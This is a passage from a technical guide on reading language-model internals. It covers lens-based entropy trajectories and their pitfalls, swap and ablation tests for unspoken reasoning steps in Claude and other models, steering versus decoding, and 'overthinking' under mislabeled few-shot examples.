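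Entropy alone doesn't reveal the tie or the long tail, because many different readouts have an entropy of 3 bits. More importantly, entropy doesn't depend on which token leads. Suppose one model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and another gives "Sydney" 0.9, with the remaining probabilities equal. Both readouts have the same entropy, although only the first model is right. *LLM Microscope* notes that models often assign high probability to wrong answers. Entropy at the last layer was still among its most useful features for predicting correctness, so right and wrong answers must differ in entropy often enough to help, even though any single low value is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

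Entropy also doesn't show whether the leading token has changed between layers. In the translation prompts of Wendler and colleagues, it went from "flower" to its Chinese equivalent while entropy stayed low. An entropy plot would show the slight rebound but not the change of language. Plotting the top token, or the ranks of both words, next to the entropy makes that change visible.

### What else changes the number

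The entropy trajectory depends on the lens. On an uninformative early state, a tuned lens falls back on average token frequencies, so its entropy will be well below the maximum, while the logit lens's entropy may be close to it. With the Jacobian lens, entropy rises when an unspoken intermediate step and an answer both rank near the top, even if the next token is certain. Computing the trajectory with two lenses shows which features depend on the choice of lens. For some uses, the choice hardly matters. *LLM Microscope* trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct, using entropy and other scores from either the logit lens or the tuned lens. Across three Llama models and two question sets, the AUROCs for the two lenses differed by less than 0.03.

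Without normalisation, entropy depends on the length of the hidden state. In the three-token toy model, where the maximum entropy is 1.58 bits, the states (3, 1) and (6, 2) both have an entropy of 1.27 bits with normalisation. Without it, the shorter state has 0.64 bits and the longer one 0.13. Because the residual stream usually grows with depth, entropy without normalisation tends to fall from layer to layer even if the relative sizes of the token logits stay the same.

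*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines layer-wise entropy without normalisation. Tan and colleagues also leave it out, because including it made their entropies less stable and harder to interpret. In every model they found high entropy in early layers and almost none at the top. Entropy fell gradually in Qwen models, but Llama models reached these low values only in the last three layers. Some of this pattern may come from the residual stream vectors growing longer across layers, and plotting their length next to the entropy would help show how much. Tan and colleagues also report that their training method works better without normalisation, but this doesn't show that unnormalised entropy is a better measure of uncertainty.

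The final normalisation's learned scale, often called the gain, also affects entropy. Doubling the gain in the toy model doubles every logit and lowers the entropy of (3, 1) from 1.27 to 0.74 bits, without changing the tokens' order. Training fits the gain to last-layer states, so an earlier layer's readout may be too sharp or too flat for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

The divisor also affects entropy. Suppose the toy model's states had a third entry that the unembedding matrix ignored. The state (3, 1, 0) would have an entropy of 1.14 bits. If a layer then added (0, 0, 6), it would not directly support any token, but the divisor would more than double and the entropy would rise to 1.47 bits. Real models appear to use this mechanism. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" that flatten the output through the final normalisation while leaving the ranking of tokens almost unchanged.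 In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without normalisation, with only slightly worse predictions, and confirmed that these neurons were then inactive.

To check whether a change in entropy comes from the scale of the logits, an analyst can rescale the logits at every layer to the same standard deviation and recompute the entropy. If a drop at layer 20 disappears, it came from larger logits, not from a change in their relative sizes. The drop could still reflect a real change in the model's confidence, since confidence can be encoded in the size of the logits, but the confidence neurons show that logits can grow without any new evidence for an answer.

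Doubling the vocabulary raises the maximum entropy by 1 bit. Gemma 2, with about 256,000 tokens, has a maximum of 18 bits, so an uninformative readout has higher entropy in Gemma 2 than in Llama-2. *ConfLayers* (2026), which uses entropy to decide which layers a model can skip, corrects for this by dividing by the maximum. Its confidence score is 1 − H/H_max, which runs from 0 for a uniform readout to 1 for a readout that puts all its probability on one token.

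Dividing entropy by its maximum for the vocabulary works well for near-uniform readouts but distorts sharp ones. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit in any vocabulary, but that is 6.4% of GPT-2's maximum and 5.6% of Gemma 2's. Raw entropy is therefore easier to compare in late layers, where readouts tend to be sharp. Spelling variants can also inflate entropy. If "Paris" with and without a leading space each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, even though both tokens give the same answer. Adding the variants' probabilities together before computing entropy reduces it to zero.

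Entropy at early layers can be uninformative. High entropy at layer 3 may mean only that the lens can't decode the state. Low entropy is no more reliable, because a lens that repeats the input token, as the logit lens does in BLOOM-560M, can give that token nearly all the probability without predicting the next one.

One way to check a layer's entropy value is to look at the top tokens. Another is to apply the lens to random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the layer's real hidden states. If the real and random vectors give about the same entropy, the value reflects the overall distribution of that layer's states rather than the prompt.

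### Entropy-Lens and the pool of candidates

*Entropy-Lens*, by Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of these trajectories. They apply the logit lens to every layer, compute the entropy and call the resulting sequence an entropy profile. For longer outputs, they either average the profiles of the generated tokens or place them side by side. To find out what information the profiles contain, they use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new profile based on the labels of the most similar known ones. This doesn't require training the language model.

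The paper's equation omits the final normalisation, but the sample program in its appendix applies it. The program normalises GPT-2's last hidden state twice, so the last entropy it computes is not that of the model's real output. The main experiments used a different library, so the error may affect only the sample program.

The first experiment compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. Each model generated text from a blank prompt. Models from the same family had similar average entropy profiles once the profiles were rescaled to the same depth. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the final layers. The classifier identified the family with an F1 score of 0.98, where F1 combines precision and recall.

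The random split between known and new profiles weakens that score as evidence for family patterns, because profiles from the same model could appear on both sides. A classifier could then name the family correctly by recognising the individual model. The classifier also identified the model's size class almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.96, as expected if it recognised individual models. A fairer test would leave out one model entirely and classify it from its relatives.

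The description of Llama is inconsistent. Entropy starts low in the small Llama models, but an appendix groups the larger ones with the GPT models, whose entropy starts high and falls. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models use the same matrix for input and output, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 does not. The low starting entropy in the small models could therefore come from the logit lens recovering the input token.

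Ali and colleagues then tested whether profiles differ by task. They took short children's stories and asked six models to continue the story, count its words or name its main idea or subject. They used 800 prompts per task, with two wordings of each instruction. To rule out simple cues, they varied the order of story and instruction and scrambled the words of some stories. The classifier separated the tasks with an AUROC of 0.95–0.98. In a similar test on two models, it distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on 150 topics with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99.

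Some of this separation must come from the outputs themselves, since a word count and a story continuation consist of different kinds of token. An additional experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the earlier layers add:

| Layers used | AUROC for the type of task |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.68 |
| Middle only | 0.79 |
| Last only | 0.77 |
| First, middle and last | 0.86 |
| All | 0.90 |

The entropy of the final output alone gives 0.77, and the full profile clearly improves on it. Profiles also partly predicted whether two models' answers to MMLU questions were correct, with AUROCs of 0.67–0.74.

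For the format test, they also replaced Shannon entropy with Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a parameter α that sets how much weight the most probable tokens get:

H_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

Shannon entropy is the limit of Rényi entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 2, the distribution with one leading token and a long tail has an entropy of 2.0 bits instead of 6.0, because the tail counts for much less, while the two-way tie stays at 1 bit. The format test gave nearly the same results for α = 0.5, 1 and 5, so its conclusion does not depend on how the measure treats improbable tokens.

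Ali and colleagues' main interpretation is that layers widen or narrow a pool of candidates for the next token, defined as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least 60%. They treat a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as widening, which they call expansion, and a fall as narrowing, which they call pruning. In support, they report that changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.74–0.88 with changes in pool size in four models, and that consecutive layers shared many of their candidates.

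Both measurements have limits. Pool size and entropy come from the same readout, and a flatter readout needs more tokens to reach 60%. The two-way tie needs two tokens, and the leader with the long tail needs 201. A high correlation shows that entropy is a fair summary of pool size, but it would appear even if the lens produced noise. The appendix describes this calculation for a single prompt, a question about Claude Shannon's birth year, so the correlations may rest on one example. Consecutive pools can also share many candidates by chance. If two consecutive readouts were almost uniform, each pool would contain about 60% of the vocabulary, and even unrelated pools would share about 60% of their tokens.

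To test whether widening and narrowing affect a model's answers, Ali and colleagues skipped layers while six models answered MMLU questions. For each question, they skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, those with the largest falls, or randomly chosen ones, varying the share skipped from 10% to 50%. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping the widening layers also did more harm than skipping the narrowing layers in three of the four Gemma models, but the reverse was true in the fourth, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

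The Llama result may have a simpler explanation. If entropy starts low and then rises to a plateau, the largest rise is likely to be near the input, and in Belrose and colleagues' test the first layer was the only one Pythia-6.9B couldn't work without. A random choice of layers rarely includes it. A better control would compare each skipped layer with others at a similar depth. "Widening" and "narrowing" are useful descriptions of the readouts, but until someone runs this control, it remains unclear whether they also describe steps in the model's computation.

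### Separate entropies for attention and feed-forward blocks

Some methods measure entropy at more than one point within a layer. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, computes separate entropy values for the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream. This gives 84 values per answer for a 28-layer model and 126 for a 42-layer model.

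The toy model shows why measuring each block's entropy separately could add information. Suppose the stream is close to zero, attention adds (4, 0) in favour of Paris and the feed-forward block adds (0, 4) in favour of London. After normalisation, each addition has an entropy of 0.95 bits, while their sum, (4, 4), gives a three-way tie with an entropy of 1.58 bits. If both blocks had added (4, 0), all three entropies would be 0.95 bits. The blocks' entropies are the same in both cases, so the conflict can be detected only by combining them with the entropy of the sum, which is higher when the blocks favour different cities.

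The objection is that a block's addition is not a full state, and the model never applies its final step to an addition alone. Yang and colleagues accept this. They describe the result as the preferences of an isolated addition, not a prediction of the next token, and argue that it is worth using because it helps detection.

As with a block's contributions to the logits, the result depends on the divisor. If the earlier state is (1, 1), the entropies are:

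| Method | Adding (2, 0) | Adding (0.02, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the addition on its own | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Divide by the size of the whole stream | 1.27 bits | 1.58 bits |
| No normalisation | 0.64 bits | 1.58 bits |

Yang and colleagues use the first method, which ignores the size of an addition. The second accounts for size but is also approximate, because removing a block would change the divisor. Baroni and colleagues measured this error for single attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, using 1,000 text sequences. Estimates with a fixed divisor differed from the heads' true direct effects by 49% of the average effect.

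Tan and colleagues normalise the block's input but not its output, then subtract the input's entropy from the output's. They interpret a positive difference as exploration and a negative one as convergence. In Qwen3-4B, the difference for feed-forward blocks was positive in layers 1–6, near zero in layers 7–26 and negative in layers 27–36. However, the difference can be positive simply because the block's output is small. In the toy model, a block that receives (3, 1) and adds (0.02, 0) supports only Paris, yet its output has about 0.3 bits more entropy than its normalised input.

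They also used the pattern to choose where to begin training. When they optimised layer 6 of Qwen3-4B first and then the whole model, it scored an average of 3.8 points higher across four sets of maths problems than it did with ordinary training. This suggests layer 6 is a good place to start, but it doesn't show that exploration happens there, because a layer can be useful to train either way.

Measuring the entropy of a block's addition can also miss the suppression of a token. Suppose a block lowers the logit of one wrong answer by 10 and leaves the logits of GPT-2's other 50,256 tokens unchanged. The entropy of its addition is 15.6 bits, the same as for a block that does nothing. If that wrong answer had been leading, the block may have decided the output. Comparing the margin before and after the block would reveal this.

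### Other quantities called entropy

Several other measures have similar names but describe different probabilities:

| Measure | What the probabilities cover | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise entropy | Tokens in one readout | Hidden states from one run |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of several sampled answers | Repeated sampling |
| Attention entropy | Positions that one attention head draws on | Attention weights |
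| Matrix entropy | Directions in which a layer's hidden states vary | Hidden states at many positions |
| Chain-of-thought entropy | Final answers sampled after each written step | Repeated sampling at each step |

Semantic entropy measures the entropy of sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. If eight of ten samples mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, however many wordings the samples use. Layer-wise entropy at the first position of the answer could be much higher, because the same answer can begin with "Paris", "The" or "It".

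Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights over the text. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), attention entropy rose in every model as the models generated answers, while output entropy fell in some and rose in others. Part of the rise in attention entropy may come from the text getting longer, since the maximum possible entropy grows from 3.3 bits for 10 positions to 10 bits for 1,000.

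Matrix entropy is computed from the hidden states at one layer, without using the vocabulary. It is high when those states vary in many directions and low when they lie along a few. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that matrix entropy peaked around layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, where readout entropy is usually falling or already low. Both can be true because, if each position sharply predicts a different token, every readout has low entropy while the hidden states differ widely.

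Chain-of-thought entropy is measured across written reasoning steps instead of layers, so it needs no access to hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated an earlier study of this measure. After each step of a solution, the model completed the problem five times, and the study computed the entropy of the five final answers, which cannot exceed 2.3 bits. In Qwen2.5-7B, solutions whose entropy never rose between steps, beyond a tiny tolerance, were correct more often than the others, by 9.6 percentage points on school-level maths problems and 27.5 on harder ones. The total drop in entropy was unrelated to correctness on the easier set but had a rank correlation of 0.41 with it on the harder set. These results do not automatically apply to layers, because a fall in entropy between written steps means that the sampled answers agree more, whereas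 a fall between layers can come from larger logits alone.

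## Finding unspoken steps and testing whether the model uses them

Entropy measures how spread out a readout is, but not whether it contains a particular word. To find an unspoken step, such as "spider" before the answer "8", an analyst has to track a chosen word's rank through the layers. A high rank doesn't show that the model uses the word, because a hidden state can contain a word that has no effect on the answer. To test for use, the analyst has to change the word's representation inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match.

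### The procedure

The most detailed examples come from Gurnee and colleagues. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write prompts whose middle step is known. The step should be a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The analyst also needs an alternative of the same kind that leads to a different answer. For a question about a spider's legs, "ant" works because ants have six. "Scorpion" does not, because scorpions also have eight.
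2. Choose the position to read, since a step can appear before the last one. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about a painting, the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven" partway through the word "crookedly".
3. Record the step's rank at every layer, along with the ranks of similar words. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already ranked "whale", "fish" and "ocean" highly. A high rank for "spider" therefore means little if "ant" and "bee" rank just as high.
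4. Remove the step from the hidden state or exchange it for the alternative, let the remaining layers run, and compare the answers.

### How to remove or swap a step

Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state space. The more of that direction the hidden state contains, the higher the token's score. For the logit lens, the direction is the token's row of the unembedding matrix W_U. For the Jacobian lens, it is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ.

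Removing a direction is called ablation. It subtracts the part of the hidden state h that lies along the direction v:

h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

If the answer changes after an ablation, the cause may be general damage to the hidden state. A swap makes a more specific prediction: exchanging "spider" for "ant" should produce "6", not just anything other than "8". With v_s as the direction of the original step and v_t as that of the alternative, the lens-coordinate swap is

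V = [v_s v_t], c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ finds how much of each direction the hidden state contains, and σ exchanges the two amounts. Multiplying this out gives a simpler form:

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

For example, suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The state (2.3, 0.4, 5) then contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". The swap adds 1.5 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0), which gives (1.7, 1.6, 5), a state with 0.5 units of "spider" and 2 of "ant". The third entry stays the same. The dot product of the original state with the "ant" direction is 1.7 rather than 0.5, because the two directions overlap.

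The simpler form also shows when a swap will fail. If the state contains about as much "ant" as "spider", swapping them changes almost nothing. A second swap at the next layer would largely undo the first. Gurnee and colleagues describe their swaps as clamped, which presumably means they hold the two amounts at their swapped values across layers.

The patching test on sentiment and exam questions copied an entire hidden state from one prompt to another. A swap changes only two directions, so its effect is easier to attribute to a particular concept.

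### Spiders, rhymes and sums

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position, and the top output changed from "8" to "6". The prompt doesn't mention ants, so the later layers must have worked out the number of legs from the inserted "ant".

A swap can also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When "fight" was replaced with "light" at that point, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned rhyme therefore influenced the word before it.

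Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. None of the three numbers appears in the readouts for roughly the first third of the network, and then all three rise together. The number 21 reaches first place about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

The three numbers reach first place in that order, but they might all enter the top 100 at nearly the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues also patched hidden states between runs and report that the same depths mattered for the computation. An easier check is to change one of the numbers in the prompt. If 5 replaces 4, the sequence should become 22, 44 and 51.

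### A Chinese answer that passes through English

Another prompt asks, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens shows the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", the output changed to 长 ("long"). The directions for the English words therefore influence the Chinese answer.

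Wendler and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Llama-2 with the logit lens, where "flower" gained probability before its Chinese equivalent did. Testing whether the answer depends on the English word requires an intervention, because the readout only shows which word comes first.

English is not equally prominent in every model. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the logit lens to 54 translation tasks covering 13 languages. Each prompt contained five worked examples and a word to translate. At each layer, they added up the probabilities of the word's synonyms in each language. For English-to-Chinese translation, the three models differed clearly:

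| Model | Training data | Languages in the readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mostly English | English leads until the final layers, where Chinese appears |
| Aya-23-8B | Balanced across languages | English leads, but several others, including Japanese, appear at layers 20–27 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Llama 2 with much additional Chinese | Chinese leads at most layers |

This example can't distinguish a model's internal working language from the languages of the task. The word to translate is in English, so some of the English probability may come from copying the prompt. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by translating from French. Chinese is the language of the answer, so its lead in Chinese-LLaMA-2 may only mean that the answer appears early. A translation from French to Italian would be a better test for all three models.

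Across all 54 tasks, Trinley and colleagues found that the output language affected the readouts more than the input language did. Twelve of the 13 languages had a significantly different probability when they were the output language, compared with seven when they were the input language. They made no interventions and left out the final normalisation, but their results suggest that an analyst looking for an unspoken step should search in every language prominent in the model's training data.

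### How often swaps work

Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, which require one unspoken step before the answer. For each prompt, they replaced that step with a random alternative from the same category, and counted the swap as a success only if the alternative's answer became the top output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With one trial per prompt, the gap between Haiku and the larger models is eight prompts, too few to conclude much about model size.

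Another experiment tested whether different computations use the same direction. In prompts about France, swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

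Most failures occurred where the original word's direction was already weak, as the formula predicts. Results for number words may have been poor because the model computes with small numbers in some other way, or because it represents them along directions that don't match the lens's number tokens. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the step.

A swap could also change the answer without involving an intermediate step. The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8", and "ant" some of that for "6", in which case swapping the animals would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate steps or the answers at different ranges of layers. If the animal directions worked only because they contained the answers, both swaps would take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5,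 the step swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

### Do the lens directions matter more than others?

A successful swap shows that a direction affects the answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each step without using a lens. For "China", they averaged hidden states over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the steps. They split each direction into a part that a combination of 25 Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance.

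| What they swapped, on 90 two-hop prompts | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian lens's own directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the independent directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its normal value | 6% |

The small lens part therefore had most of the effect. The remainder also had some effect, but holding the lens part fixed nearly eliminated it, so the remainder's effect came mostly from later layers using it to change the lens part.

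The Jacobian lens also did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens. On multi-step questions, ablating its direction for the unspoken step changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating either of the other lenses' directions. In all three Claude models, swaps along its directions were also substantially more likely to change the answer as predicted. The swaps are the better evidence, because an ablation that disturbs several concepts at once also produces a large KL divergence.

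In a broader ablation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept any direction whose token was among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning rather than its ability to output the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions were almost unaffected. Performance on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

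### Two tests of the tuned lens

A trained lens may rely on parts of the hidden state that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens and the model use the same directions. Their first test uses causal basis extraction, which looks for directions that influence the lens's output without assuming that they correspond to words.

The method starts by finding the direction whose removal changes the lens's readout the most. The influence of a direction v is

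σ(v) = average of D(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))

Here f is the lens, and r replaces the part of h along v with its average over the dataset. Using the average instead of zero keeps the hidden state closer to those the model normally produces. The method then finds the most influential direction at right angles to the first, then the most influential one at right angles to both, and so on. This gives a list of directions ranked by how much the lens's output depends on them.

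Belrose and colleagues then removed each of these directions from the model's hidden states and measured how much its final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but only a small one on the model.

The correlation is high, but two things may have raised it. Layer 18 is late in this 24-layer model, so only a few layers remain in which the model's computation could diverge from the lens's. Hidden states also vary much more along some directions than others, and removing a high-variance direction would change the output of almost any lens. Repeating the test with the logit lens would show how much of the correlation is specific to the tuned lens.

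Two changes of equal size can still be opposite in effect. Removing a direction might make "dog" more likely in the readout and less likely in the model's output. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks for this:

1. Take the ten directions that matter most to the lens at a given layer.
2. At one position, replace the part of the hidden state that lies along them with the corresponding part from a random other text.
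3. Record how the log-probabilities change in the lens's readout (the stimulus) and in the model's output (the response).
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes, giving more weight to tokens that the model originally considered likely.

A similarity of 1 means that the changes have the same pattern, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a lens whose log-probabilities change half as much as the model's can still score 1. In Pythia-160M, alignment was higher at later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

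Both tests support the tuned lens, even though it missed many unspoken steps on Claude. These results are compatible because the lens can use the same information as the model but convert "Mars" to "red" several layers earlier.

### Readable but unused

A word can appear in the readouts without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They asked different questions about each passage and swapped the name of its language for another, at the positions of the question's tokens. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

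| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

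Over eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap in essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often for all the tasks, so an analyst with only the readouts would have had no reason to treat the last two differently.

The swaps that failed on some questions worked on others about the same passage, so they did not fail simply because they were too weak. Analysts who report that a step is unused should include a comparison like this.

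The experiment shows only that the continuation doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" at the positions of the question. The model must still get the passage's language from somewhere to continue in Spanish, and it could get it through attention to the passage's own hidden states, which the swap left unchanged.

### Used but unreadable

The opposite error is to conclude that a model isn't using information because it doesn't appear in the readouts. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude did this well on 11 passages, but almost no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens's readouts. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

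When they asked about the length of a line instead, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the answer changed from "F" to "S". The model therefore had access to the line length in every case, but the length was readable in the readouts only when a question required it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for information of this kind on a larger scale, using function vectors. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, rather than a particular answer. To compute one, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the last position of 15 prompts that each included five worked examples. The average for the same 15 questions without examples was then subtracted. Adding the resulting vector, FV, to the hidden state on a bare question can make the model perform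 the task:

h′ = h + α · FV

The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals and first letters, with eight phrasings of each. It uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral), which gives 72 combinations of task and model. The study counts steering with the vector as successful if accuracy exceeds 10% at the best layer and strength. It counts the logit lens as successful if, at its best layer, the lens ranks the correct token in the top ten on more than 10% of questions.

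| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

It was more common for steering to produce an answer that the lens could not read than for the lens to read an answer that steering could not produce. Nadaf had expected to find the latter. On first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, steering reached 96% accuracy with the best of the eight phrasings and 78% on average across all eight, while the lens succeeded on 4.7% of questions. On capitals in the base Llama, steering reached 88% with the best phrasing and 67% on average, while the lens succeeded on 5.6%.

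These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lens results come from runs without the function vector. The base Llama answered only 8% of the bare capital questions correctly, so a working lens should rarely show the right capital in those runs. Nadaf also applied the lens to the runs steered with the function vector, which is the fair comparison, and the capital still reached the top ten on at most 7.8% of questions for any phrasing or layer.

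This second result is surprising because the logit lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer. If the steered model began its answers with the right capital, the capital would have to rank first there. The scoring may explain the mismatch. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the first token. A model that wrote a line break and then "Paris" would count as steerable but not readable. For first letters, the scoring rule seems to accept the letter anywhere in the output, so a model that repeated the word would pass.

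Nadaf also tried two stronger ways of reading the unsteered states. The first was a simplified tuned lens that could only rescale and shift each entry of the hidden state. It made the answer readable in just one of 14 cases, some of which are missing from the main table. This lens can't combine entries, so it is a much weaker test than the full tuned lens.

The second was a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the hidden state and tested on inputs it had not seen. As a control, an identical network was trained on randomly shuffled answers. The real network beat the control by a sufficient margin in five of the ten steerable-but-unreadable cases. On first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it ranked the right letter in the top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. The letter was clearly present in a form that the unembedding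 matrix couldn't decode, but the small network can't show whether the model used it.

The paper describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them involve the colours of objects, a task with only about eight possible answers, so a list of ten guesses can include every answer. The control network scored 88–99% by learning which colours were common. The real network could score little higher than that, so these three cases don't show that the information is absent.

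The function vectors are the most direct evidence that a model can use information the logit lens cannot read. Nadaf applied the logit lens to each vector and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The average was between 0.3% and 3.5%, depending on the model. The past-tense vector gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even though adding it made the model form past tenses with over 90% accuracy.

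A low count of correct answers is to be expected, though, because the same vector works for every country and so can't contain the right capital for each one. A more useful test is whether a lens shows the name of the task, such as "capital" or "past". The fragments suggest that the logit lens doesn't, but the vectors often work best in early layers, where this lens is unreliable. For capitals in the base Llama, for example, the best layer was on average between 6 and 7 of 32. The Jacobian lens might do better, but only on vectors that work in the middle layers.

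## When the answer changes between middle and late layers

Sometimes a lens shows the right answer in the middle layers, but the model still outputs a wrong one. Suppose a 28-layer model has these margins for the right answer over its main rival:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The right answer leads at layers 12 to 20 but is behind by layer 24. A logit lens reading at layer 16 leaves out what later layers add, so by this measure layers 17 to 28 together turn a right answer into a wrong one. The margin between the two answers' logits doesn't show whether these layers lowered the right answer's logit or raised the wrong answer's, so an analyst should plot both logits, along with the two answers' total probability.

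The trajectory shows that the decoded answer changed between layers. A common interpretation is that the model knew the answer and overrode it, but that is a much stronger claim and needs more evidence.

### Overthinking in prompts with wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues made the best-known case for this interpretation and call the pattern overthinking. Their prompts contain up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. In the misleading version, every example is mislabeled in a consistent way. In a film-review task, for instance, every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, with 1,000 prompts for each combination.

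In the 28-layer GPT-J, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after 40 wrong examples than after 40 right ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model also became about twice as likely to output the wrong label that the examples pointed to, so it was copying their pattern rather than guessing at random.

Under the logit lens, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, then kept rising with right examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where the accuracies diverge "critical layers" and locate them by finding the first layer where the gap reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In all 11 models, some intermediate layer did better than the last one when the examples were wrong.

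They then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16:

| Average accuracy in GPT-J | Wrong labels | Right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without the late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without the late layers' attention blocks | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without the late layers' feed-forward blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Nearly all of the damage came from late attention, which can carry labels from the examples to the final position. Removing the late layers had a smaller effect in other models, raising accuracy with wrong labels from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX.

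GPT-J's net gain of 10.3 points means that on at least one prompt in ten, the right answer was ahead at layer 16 and lost later. But the wrong examples already had an effect by layer 16. The gap between right and wrong labels was 16.3 points there, more than half of the 28.1-point gap at the last layer.

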